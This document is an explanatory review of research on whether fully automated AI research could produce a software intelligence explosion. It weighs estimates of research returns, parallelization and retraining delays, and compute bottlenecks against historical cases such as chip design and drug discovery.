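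A measure of AI progress can become infinite without intelligence becoming unlimited. Ord gives the example of a system's average time between mistakes, which becomes infinite once the system stops making them, while its percentage of correct answers only reaches 100. He applies the point to METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long those tasks take a skilled person. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks METR tests, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

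### Limits to working in parallel

In the Jones equation, a company with millions of AI researchers can always shorten each generation by putting more of them on every step. At λ = 0.6, a million times as much effort speeds up improvement by a factor of about 4,000, so a doubling that used to take a year takes a little over two hours.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Phil Trammell (2026) argues that no such extrapolation can be right. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. AI research has the same problem. Some calculations in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, and extra chips let researchers run more experiments at once but don't shorten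 any of them. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find.

In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three automated laboratories working in parallel reached given levels of accuracy sooner than a single laboratory did. But they duplicated some of the work, and their total cost was $280, compared with $92 for the single laboratory.

Trammell concludes that today's tools limit how much research effort a company can use at once. He calls tools that raise this limit "parallelization technology" and gives Anthropic's software for running teams of agents as an example. Better tools can keep raising the limit, but developing them is also research, with its own limits on parallel work.

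This weakens a common way of forecasting an explosion. Forecasters compare how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research effort has grown. If algorithms have improved faster, they infer that r exceeds 1 and that progress will accelerate once AI does all the research. But Trammell thinks that researchers and equipment have usually been scarcer than the means of coordinating them. If so, the ceiling rarely mattered in the past, and the historical record contains little information about what happens when effort suddenly multiplies. The comparison can still provide evidence against an explosion, because if algorithms had improved more slowly than effort grew, the loop would not explode in Trammell's model either.

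Everything then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. With λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and AI doing all the research, the number of AI researchers doubles whenever A doubles. Trammell's three cases then look like this:

- If the ceiling also at least doubles with each doubling of A, it never gets in the way, and the standard result holds.
- If it rises by less than that but by more than about 59 per cent, growth still accelerates, only more slowly.
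- If it rises by about 59 per cent, this just offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth then stays steady.

A forecast in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) depends on this question. It uses historical estimates of the returns to research across the economy to predict that a decade of growth in AI research effort would raise the level of technology to around 50 times its starting point, equivalent to more than 300 years of ordinary progress. According to a note that credits Trammell, a fast-growing population of AI researchers might do the easily divided tasks first, so that each additional researcher helps less. That would make the gain smaller, though nobody knows by how much.

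Trammell does not predict that the ceiling will prevent or even delay an explosion. He expects the switch from human to AI researchers to raise it sharply, since new copies can start with everything their predecessors knew, without years of training. Research can also speed up without more researchers if each one becomes more intelligent. Ord similarly argues that models in which A stands for efficiency describe an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, and so may understate what is possible. But Trammell shares Nathan Lambert's worry that similar agents propose similar ideas.

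Researchers could in principle measure the ceiling. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task, such as making a small language model called NanoGPT cheaper to train, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. The ceiling for that task would be the point at which extra agents stop helping. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast the ceiling rises.

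### Retraining each new model

Training is the longest unavoidable wait in the loop today. Chan and colleagues note that a run can take three months or more. If every generation of models has to be trained from scratch, even brilliant AI researchers would have to wait for the next one to finish training.

Tom Davidson examined this objection in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). His central estimate is that, once AI does all the research, software efficiency has to double about five times before software research runs twice as fast. The example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 has the same rate of acceleration. For the whole loop to run twice as fast, training must also take half as long. The company can halve training time by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute,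 instead of a better model with the same compute. It therefore needs six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer.

This calculation assumes that companies have been shortening their training runs as research sped up. Davidson also ran a simple simulation of a sudden start, in which AI takes over while training runs are still long and software is already improving about ten times as fast as it did in early 2025. Half of the compute goes to finding better algorithms and half to retraining. The table gives the number of months until the simulation blows up.

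| Software doublings needed to double the pace of software research | Without retraining | Initial training run of 100 days | Initial training run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining roughly triples the wait if the initial run takes 100 days and roughly doubles it if the run takes 30. In what he calls a rough research note, Davidson concludes that an explosion would be unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs had already become shorter or other kinds of improvement turned out to be large.

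The simulation can reach infinity only because it retrains the AI continuously, so any extra training immediately makes the researchers more productive. If each training run had a minimum length, Ord's theorem would rule out reaching infinity. The figures are better read as the time until research becomes extremely fast.

One reply to the objection is that companies can improve a model without retraining it from scratch, through fine-tuning, better prompts or better tools. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single innovations of this kind often improved performance in a particular domain as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase. Davidson's simulation with retraining leaves these gains out, so it may exaggerate the delay. But these gains build on an existing model, and may run out if nobody trains a better one.

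The other reply is that training becomes more efficient. If it becomes 30 times as efficient, a company can cut its runs to a third of their length and use the remaining tenfold gain to build a larger model. A two-month run would then take about three weeks. Companies also choose how long to train, and would have good reason to choose shorter runs if a model might be out of date before it was finished.

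Training runs that keep getting shorter might level off at two weeks, and even runs that approach zero length might shrink too slowly for a blow-up. Eth and Davidson are therefore too optimistic when they say that runs could eventually approach zero length as long as each can be somewhat shorter than the last. Using less compute shortens a run only if the company can still spread the work over the same number of chips, and Davidson warns that retraining could otherwise cause much longer delays. Eth and Davidson's more cautious conclusion, that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, is easier to defend. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how severe the delay would be, and that it is unclear how far either workaround can go.

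### Fast growth with a minimum delay

A minimum generation time prevents progress from becoming infinite in a finite time, but growth can still keep accelerating if each generation brings a larger proportional gain than the last. If the proportional gain stays constant, growth speeds up while the generations get shorter, then settles at a fast exponential rate. Ord finds this second path quite plausible and expects progress to level off later as the remaining improvements run out. He adds that AI research would be dangerous even if it became ten times faster and then accelerated no further.

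Progress that fast is possible even with long delays if each generation improves enough. Algorithmic efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2026, measured by the training needed to match GPT-2. To fit ten years of such progress into one, with a new generation every three months, each generation would have to be about ten times as efficient as the last. With a new generation every month, a 2.2-fold improvement each time would be enough.

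## Historical data on research effort and progress

Gains of that size would require research to stay productive as AI labour multiplies. This makes r, the returns to research, the most important number in the debate. Nobody has yet observed r with AI doing all the research. Existing estimates compare how fast a technology improved with how fast research effort on it grew, in periods when people did the work.

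### Chips, crops and the whole economy

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, is the best-known comparison of research effort and progress. It pairs a measure of output, such as the density of transistors on a chip, with a measure of the research behind it. It measures research effort as R&D spending divided by researchers' wages, which gives an equivalent number of people, so that rising pay doesn't count as rising effort.

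Chip density doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to the mid-2010s. By the end of that period, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start. Bloom and his co-authors also found falling research productivity in agriculture, medicine and the US economy as a whole. They found that US research effort has to double every 13 years to keep output per person growing at a constant rate.

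Ideas got harder to find in both chipmaking and the wider US economy, but r differed greatly between them. Over about 43 years, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times, so r was about 5. US output per person doubles roughly every 35 years and research effort every 13, so r for the whole economy is a little under 0.4. If the number of chip researchers had risen in step with chip density, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find. In the wider economy, growth would have slowed if research effort had risen in step with output per person.

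Eth and Davidson report similar figures for the price of computing, from Davidson's earlier work. He estimated r at about 7 for computing hardware over its history, and at about 5 between 2006 and 2022 for graphics processors, the chips used for most AI. They suspect both figures are somewhat too high.

The industries with usable data may not be typical. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) quotes Bloom and his co-authors, who left the falling price of light out of their study because they did not know how to add up the research behind generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, which all contributed to it. AI software has the same problem because it draws on ideas from many fields.

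### Estimates of r for AI software

Erdil and colleagues compare the simple ratio of growth rates with three statistical methods that fit the Jones equation to data. Computer chess offers some of the best data. Developers have updated the open-source chess engine Stockfish frequently since 2013, and they can measure how much less computation a new version needs to play as well as an old one. Even in this record, progress was uneven, with a jump in efficiency in 2020 when the developers introduced neural networks.

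Eth and Davidson collected estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute, for chess and four other fields. They also made a rough estimate for algorithms in general by dividing the median improvement across many classes of algorithm (28 per cent a year) by the growth in US programming jobs and computer science degrees (about 7 per cent a year). They advise being especially cautious about that result.

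| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Chess is the only field here with a central estimate below 1. Eth and Davidson consider image recognition more relevant to frontier AI, but the estimate for image recognition is uncertain, with a 5th percentile of 0.8 and a 95th percentile of 2.4.

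They then adjust these figures by judgement. Better prompting, fine-tuning and scaffolding multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities that efficiency measures miss might double it again. Their best guess is therefore about 1 to 4, which they cut to between 0.5 and 2 because a loop running on fixed hardware would lack the growing compute that past researchers had. Nobody has measured these adjustments directly, and they are as large as the differences between most of the fields.

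Ho and Whitfill (2025), two of the researchers behind the most cited estimates, looked at image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They used the number of published papers in OpenAlex, a database of academic work, as a proxy for research effort, though Chan and colleagues describe the measure as a count of unique authors. For output, Ho and Whitfill used earlier estimates of how fast software had improved in each field.

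These estimates give only an average growth rate, so Ho and Whitfill could not fit the equation year by year. Instead, they used Bayesian inference, which starts from a broad range of plausible values for λ and β and gives more weight to the combinations that fit the data. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models.

Chan and colleagues report 90 per cent credible intervals, which should contain the true value with 90 per cent probability if the model is right. The interval is 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, and 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71 for the other two fields. The intervals for those two fields include values at which progress would fade even if AI did all the research.

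### Counting compute as well as people

Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't rely on papers. They compared the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute spending after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 with the growth in the training efficiency of language models. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, compute spending about 3.7-fold and efficiency about threefold.

They then had to weight the two inputs. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which gives compute a share of 59 per cent. A fuller calculation, which counts only research staff and includes their shares in the company, raises this to about 75 per cent. Ho and Whitfill settled on roughly two-thirds. The value of r depends heavily on how the calculation treats compute:

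| Treatment of research inputs | r |
|---|---|
| Staff only | 1.3 |
| Staff and compute, both growing | 0.96 |
| Staff and compute, with compute then held fixed | 0.3 |

In the first row, researchers get credit for all progress, including improvements they found only because they had more chips to experiment on. In the second, the credit is split between labour and compute. In the last row, research still needs both inputs, but only AI labour grows as the software improves. Ho and Whitfill assume the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is exactly 1, so fixed compute slows progress without stopping it. Labour then provides only a third of the effect of total effort, so r falls by two-thirds.

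With the same correction, their estimates based on papers fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. An estimate of r above 1 is therefore evidence for a self-sustaining loop only if compute matters much less to research than its share of spending suggests, or if AI labour can replace compute fairly easily.

Most studies measure output by training efficiency, or how little compute it takes to build a model. But the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency, or how little compute it takes to run the finished model. A more recent estimate, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), therefore starts with the fall in the inference compute needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Excluding gains from better hardware, inference efficiency improved about 3.2-fold a year.

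The inference figure comes from the prices of a small set of open models over a short period, so the paper pools it with three estimates of training efficiency, for a pooled figure of about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at frontier laboratories grew about 2.3- to 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the growth rates gives an r of about 1.05 to 1.08, or roughly 1.35 with the inference figure alone. Both results leave compute out of the research input, so they belong in the first row of the table. If the pooled figure is right, even a small contribution from growing compute would push r below 1.

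### What could bias the estimates

Counting papers or staff misses much of the research that contributes to AI. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which let a signal skip some of a network's layers. Language models use them, but they owe much to work on image recognition, which a count of language papers leaves out. A count of OpenAI's staff leaves out academics altogether. Ho and Whitfill think staff and compute have probably both grown more slowly in academia than in the companies. If so, a broader measure of effort would grow more slowly and r would be higher. But they note that academic ideas may contribute less than their number suggests, because many might not work at the scale of frontier models.

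Narrow measures can also mislead because a new field starts with few people, so its workforce can grow very fast for a while even if the research that supports it grows slowly. Erdil and colleagues think current methods cannot settle the choice between narrow and broad measures. They would like to choose the measure that best explains progress, but they often find that no measure of effort explains it significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect.

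Measurements of progress are just as uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of five to 14 months. OpenAI's staff has doubled about every ten months since late 2022. Combining these figures, although they cover different periods, would give an r of about 1.2 at the central estimate, 2 at the fast end of the interval and 0.7 at the slow end. Cunningham and colleagues count the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the companies among the biggest unknowns.

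Estimates that separate the effect of better algorithms from that of bigger training runs may also be biased. A widely used 2024 study from Epoch AI fitted an equation relating models' prediction errors to their size, training data and year of publication, and attributed the remaining improvement over time to algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this method gives biased estimates if companies choose how much compute to use partly based on algorithmic quality that the study cannot observe. For example, if companies give their best algorithms the largest runs, the equation will attribute some of the algorithms' gains to compute.

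Growth in compute, by contrast, biases the historical estimates of r upward, because some algorithms, such as the transformer used in today's language models, bring large gains only at large scale. Chan and colleagues conclude that r on a fixed stock of chips would be lower than these estimates.

The separate values of λ and β are even less reliable than r. Averaged over Ho and Whitfill's three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes improvements come 2.6 times as fast, although duplication and waiting should keep the speedup below a factor of two. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable. Their hope is reasonable because, when effort and output both grow at steady rates, the data determine only the ratio. For example, a λ of 0.6 with a β of 0.43 would fit the same trend as 1.40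 with 1.01.

Other evidence points to a much lower λ. According to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, Erdil and colleagues found a λ of around 0.4 for human labour on Stockfish. They also cite a survey of many studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs at the same time. At a given r, a lower λ makes any acceleration much slower.

### From r to a date

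Chan and colleagues use the two averages to estimate how quickly progress would accelerate once AI does all the research. The growth rate of software quality, A, would then be proportional to A^(λ−β), here A^0.39. Each doubling of A would therefore raise the growth rate by about 31 per cent, so each doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. The growth rate would rise tenfold after about 8.5 doublings.

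They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast software alone improves training efficiency. The next three take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months, and the first nine take about 17 months in total. By then, progress that takes a year today would take about five weeks.

The calculation assumes that λ and β stay constant, that neither compute nor data limits research, and that the AI workforce grows in proportion to software quality. Chan and colleagues call the last assumption potentially questionable when better software makes AI systems more capable instead of cheaper to run. They also leave out the training delays between generations of models.

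The first doubling time also matters, because every later one scales with it. Ho and Whitfill's figure for efficiency growth implies a doubling every 7.6 months, which would lengthen the 17 months to about 29. Their credible intervals allow for far bigger differences. With λ still at 1.40 and an r of 2.09, progress would reach the tenfold pace after about ten months. With an r of 0.73, each doubling would take 44 per cent longer than the last, and progress would never reach that pace.

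Using a more realistic λ while keeping r at Chan and colleagues' value of about 1.39 gives a very different picture:

| λ | β | Rise in software quality before progress is ten times as fast | Months needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | about 370-fold | 17 |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | about 3,900-fold | 23 |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | about a millionfold | 37 |
| 0.40 | 0.29 | about 900-millionfold | 54 |

The wait roughly triples between the first row and the last, but the improvement needed grows more than two-million-fold. A 370-fold gain on fixed hardware is easy to imagine, since the training needed to match GPT-2 fell by more than that in seven years, though compute was also growing then. A 900-million-fold gain might exceed what any software can achieve on the same chips. With λ at 0.4, the loop would still pass the test for self-sustaining acceleration, but it could run out of possible improvements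 long before it compressed a decade of progress into a year.

In one respect, the 17 months may be too long. The calculation starts at today's pace, which assumes that replacing a few thousand researchers with millions of AI systems brings no immediate jump in speed. If full automation immediately made progress five times as fast, the first doubling would take less than a month. The further tenfold increase would then take about three and a half months.

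Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden included both this initial speed-up and a ceiling on software improvement in their 2025 simulation, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They varied three uncertain quantities: how much faster progress becomes when AI takes over the research, the starting value of r, and how far software can improve. In their model, r falls as software approaches the ceiling.

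They judged it likely that software improvements alone would produce more than three years of AI progress, at the recent overall rate, in less than a year. They thought it somewhat unlikely that the gain would exceed ten years of progress. This explosion is smaller than the one the Jones equation produces with a constant r, but still very large. Much of it could come from the initial jump, which does not require r to exceed 1. The inputs are largely guesses, so the probabilities describe the authors' uncertainty more than any observed pattern.

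### Cheaper tools in drug discovery

Automation has made research cheaper before, but the pharmaceutical industry is the most discouraging precedent. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Scannell et al., 2012) found that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of R&D had halved about every nine years since 1950. This happened even as robots began testing huge collections of molecules against target proteins, and gene sequencing became faster and cheaper by many orders of magnitude.

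Rising costs can cancel out such large savings. Suppose, with invented figures, that screening molecules accounts for a tenth of the cost of a new drug. Making it ten times cheaper lowers the total by 9 per cent. If the cost of a drug doubles every nine years, the total returns to its original level after about 15 months.

Cheaper screening is close to a one-time saving, because once a step costs almost nothing, there is little left to save. Sequencing brought repeated savings over decades. Neither changed the drug industry's overall costs much, because most of the money goes on developing drugs and testing them in people, and cheaper laboratory work does little to shorten a clinical trial.

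Scannell and colleagues offer further explanations that bear on r. A new drug has to improve on all the existing ones, and effective older drugs stay on the market as cheap competition, so each success makes the next one harder. They also suspect that companies trust brute-force screening too much, because a molecule that acts on an isolated protein may do nothing useful in a patient. Producing more candidates then leads to more failures in expensive trials. The tools may still have helped, since costs might have risen even faster without them.

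AI research could waste its savings in the same way if AI systems produced thousands of plausible ideas that worked in small tests but failed in large training runs. But no step in AI research takes as long as a series of clinical trials, and researchers can test most ideas entirely on computers. The drug industry also had cheaper tools but no feedback loop, because a new drug doesn't help chemists find the next one.

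### Software that helps design chips

Chip design had a feedback loop, which Chan and colleagues cite as an example from a past technology. In the 1970s, engineers still drew much of a chip's layout by hand. Software gradually took over placing components and routing the wires between them, and then began converting written descriptions of what a chip should do into circuits. This software ran on computers that its earlier versions had helped design.

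Each generation of tools brought new savings by letting engineers handle far more transistors. Yet chip density kept doubling at about the same pace, and each doubling needed more researchers than the last. Companies used the savings to build more complicated chips, and much of the industry's research went into manufacturing smaller transistors, which kept getting harder. Without the tools, the number of researchers would presumably have had to rise by much more than 18-fold.

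This history also shows how estimates of r can be too high. Bloom and his co-authors measured research effort by spending, which leaves out how much more a researcher could do with a faster computer. If the feedback loop between chips and design tools had a strength of 0.5, it would have doubled the growth that a steadily expanding workforce could sustain by itself, and the true r would be 2.5 instead of 5. Estimates for AI may have the same error. Any help that coding assistants gave researchers after 2022 sped up progress without adding to the number of staff, so it raises the estimate of r. Using that estimate to predict what happens when AI does the research counts part of the feedback twice.

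The feedback loop in chip design stayed too weak to sustain acceleration because faster computers took over only some of the work. Engineers still decided what to build, and each new generation of chips required better factories. AI research depends less on factories as long as progress comes from software, and a better model can take over tasks that its predecessor left to people. Chan and colleagues think this growth in the share of work that AI does may distinguish it from earlier technologies. For now, people still choose many of the experiments and interpret the results, so AI research resembles chip design more than it would if it were fully automated.

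## Whether more AI researchers can make up for limited compute

Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, but those researchers also need chips to test their ideas. An AI researcher has to train models to find out whether a new training method works, and each run occupies hardware for hours or weeks. If a company's AI workforce grew a hundredfold while its number of chips stayed the same, most of the new researchers might spend their time waiting for chips to run experiments.

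Tom Davidson considers the objection that limited compute would eventually slow progress in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), then argues against it. According to the objection, good planning can get more out of a fixed stock of chips for a while. But ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more tests than the last, and progress slows once researchers can't use the chips any more efficiently.

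### What happens when only labour grows

How soon the slowdown comes depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute, which economists write as σ (sigma). The usual formula treats σ as constant. For a laboratory that initially spends equal amounts on compute (K) and labour (L), it is:

research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose compute and labour both start at 1, and AI raises labour to 100 while compute stays fixed. If σ is 2, ρ is ½. The sum in brackets is then ½ + ½ × 10 = 5.5, and squaring it gives about 30 times the original effort. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1. The sum is then ½ + ½ × 0.01 = 0.505, and its reciprocal gives roughly twice the original effort. Even unlimited labour would only lower the sum to 0.5, which exactly doubles effort. If σ is 1, the formula becomes √(KL), and effort rises tenfold.

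| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour | Highest possible effort | r needed for acceleration at 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit | 1.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 | 3.5 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 101 |

The last column applies the loop condition from the growth models. With compute fixed and AI doing all the research, the condition is that r times the elasticity of effort with respect to labour exceeds 1. At σ = 1 that elasticity stays at one half however many AI researchers there are, so r has to exceed 2. When σ is below 1, the elasticity falls as researchers are added, so the required r keeps rising.

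Whitfill and Wu derive the long-run conditions for an explosion in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If σ is above 1, the condition doesn't depend on compute, and r only has to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, acceleration eventually stops unless ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider it implausible that ideas get easier to find, since human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

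Even with a low σ, the pace of progress could still jump. At σ = 0.83, a hundredfold rise in labour multiplies research effort by six, which makes progress about three times as fast if λ is 0.6. But at that σ, the feedback loop would need an r of 3.5 to keep accelerating, far above most estimates for AI.

### Evidence from wages and compute prices

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of four companies: DeepMind (2014–2024), OpenAI (2016–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. A company that can easily replace people with compute would then buy far more compute per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions would keep the ratio about the same. If companies minimise their costs, σ is the percentage rise in compute per employee that goes with a 1 per cent rise in wages relative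 to the price of compute.

This method gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for uncertainty in the underlying data. Labour and compute would then be good substitutes, and limited compute would not prevent an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu's second version counts experiments instead of raw compute, and assumes that a useful experiment has to grow with the company's largest training runs. This reverses the change in prices. In an invented example, if compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest run grows a hundredfold, an experiment of fixed size costs a tenth as much, but one that uses a hundredth of the largest run's compute costs ten times as much. Companies did little to replace such experiments with people, and the estimate of σ drops to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.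 If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

| Sample or method | σ, counting compute | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in labour costs | 2.77 | 0.13 |

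Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar. But calculating compute prices differently lowers the first estimate to just below 1, which changes the conclusion about an explosion.

It is hard to choose between the two versions. The first has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the analysis completely changed the result, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. The second also has a serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and the estimate depends on how staff numbers changed. They warn that it could be "badly wrong" if the true ratio changed much over time.

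Other data are also rough. The staff counts include people outside research, many wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips some companies used. The dataset has fewer than 30 observations, and training runs grew so steadily that their effect is hard to separate from that of prices. The analysis also treats all labour as alike, so it does not show how much cleverer or faster researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. Companies could measure σ more directly by randomly giving teams different amounts of labour and compute.

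The two versions show that the dispute depends on whether better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Suppose researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed capability. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency then halves the compute for such an experiment, so the same chips support twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Research effort doubles whatever σ is, and r again only has to exceed 1 for an explosion. But if an experiment always has to use, say, a hundredth of the largest run's compute, better algorithms improve the model each experiment trains without allowing more experiments. Only labour then grows, and σ determines how much that can raise research effort.

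### How much compute goes to experiments

Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues also cite similar estimates by Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu for Chinese companies, made in March 2026, and by another group for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

On these figures, giving up its final training runs would have given OpenAI only 11 per cent more compute for experiments, too little to relieve a shortage. Its experiment compute would also have covered few near-frontier experiments, only nine repeats of the year's final runs or 900 experiments at a hundredth of their combined size. A million AI researchers would have had fewer than one of these smaller experiments for every thousand of them.

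But a high share does not mean that σ is low. Spending shares indicate how much a little more compute would help today, not what would happen if labour grew a hundredfold. A laboratory might spend heavily on experiments because nothing else can replace them, or because running another experiment is cheaper than paying a researcher to think for longer. In the second case, cheap AI labour could save a lot of compute.

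The 90 per cent is also a share of R&D compute, which excludes salaries, and it covers all training that did not go into a public product, which could include large runs for models that OpenAI never released. Whitfill and Wu probably separate research from training differently in their ratio of one part research to three parts training, which is also for OpenAI in 2024. Using nine to one in every year instead would not change their estimates of σ, which depend only on changes in the ratio.

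### Algorithms that need scale

Compute also affects how much a new algorithm helps. One well-known estimate is that the training efficiency of language models rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this estimated gain.

They began with a small Transformer language model and reversed its improvements one at a time, measuring how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from the LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced, they cut it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7. Including published estimates for better data and other changes that they didn't test brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

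Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach modest accuracy, but only a twenty-ninth to reach higher accuracy. If that trend continued, the advantage would be 77 times at the scale of training runs in 2017 and about 350 times at the scale of those in 2023.

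A second change also mattered more at scale. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that developers who followed an earlier rule were making their models too large and training them on too little data. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that correcting this reduced the compute needed by a further factor of 3.7 at the 2023 scale, and that everything else they considered reduced it by a factor of 2.6. Including the first change, the gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, or nearly 12 doublings, of which the two scale-dependent changes account for more than ten. Someone limited to very small training runs might have gained only 20-fold in total.

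These multipliers depend heavily on extrapolation. The 2023 figure applies to training runs many thousands of times larger than the experiments, and a small error in the slope for LSTMs would change it considerably. LSTMs might also have scaled better with more careful tuning. The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact size of that advantage in 2023. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data and did not cover the reasoning methods that became important after 2023. Their total is still too small by a factor of 6.5 to explain the original estimate.

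If they are broadly right, the upward bias that growing compute gives to historical estimates of r could be large. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a company that keeps the same modern design and trains it with more compute each year. Although nobody has discovered anything, the design's efficiency appears to rise by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer.

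Using somewhat different figures from the same research, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that with fixed compute, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. Almost all of the remaining progress would have come from the switch to Transformers. Given the actual growth in research effort, this slower doubling would cut r by nearly half, for example from 1.2 to 0.65, about the same cut as Eth and Davidson made by judgement.

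Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have turned to methods that need scale because compute was growing. They imagine a world in which researchers already know how to build superintelligence but lack the chips to run it. One reason we don't live in that world may be that nobody had an incentive to look for such algorithms. By the same reasoning, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for methods that suit those chips. The modest gains from smaller improvements since 2017 are only weak evidence against this, because few researchers were trying to make tiny models as good as possible.

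Forethought suggests that scale-dependence could even make an explosion more likely. Each increase in compute may make a new set of algorithms worth finding. Companies have scaled up so quickly that they may have left many of these algorithms undiscovered, and large numbers of AI researchers could then make rapid progress without any new chips. But if compute stopped growing, the supply of new algorithms could run out, and the faster progress would then be temporary.

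### Getting more from the same chips

People who expect limited compute to stop an explosion often use estimates of σ from other industries, which Davidson puts at about 0.45 to 0.87. Under the formula above, unlimited labour could speed up research between 2 and about 100 times for values in this range. Researchers at Epoch AI used a value of 0.7 from US manufacturing to argue that an explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

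Davidson gives several reasons to distrust this comparison. The studies mostly cover short periods in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by a factor of many thousands. Over longer periods, companies find ways of working that make better use of whatever is plentiful, and estimates of σ are closer to 1. Davidson thinks AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of decades. This may be too optimistic, since they would have to find out which new ways of working succeed, which could take experiments.

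He also infers σ from how fast research could go with unlimited, brilliant labour. Such a workforce could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every piece of software involved. He finds a limit of less than ten times today's pace implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, which puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. The estimate is an informed guess, based partly on conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe in a lower limit.

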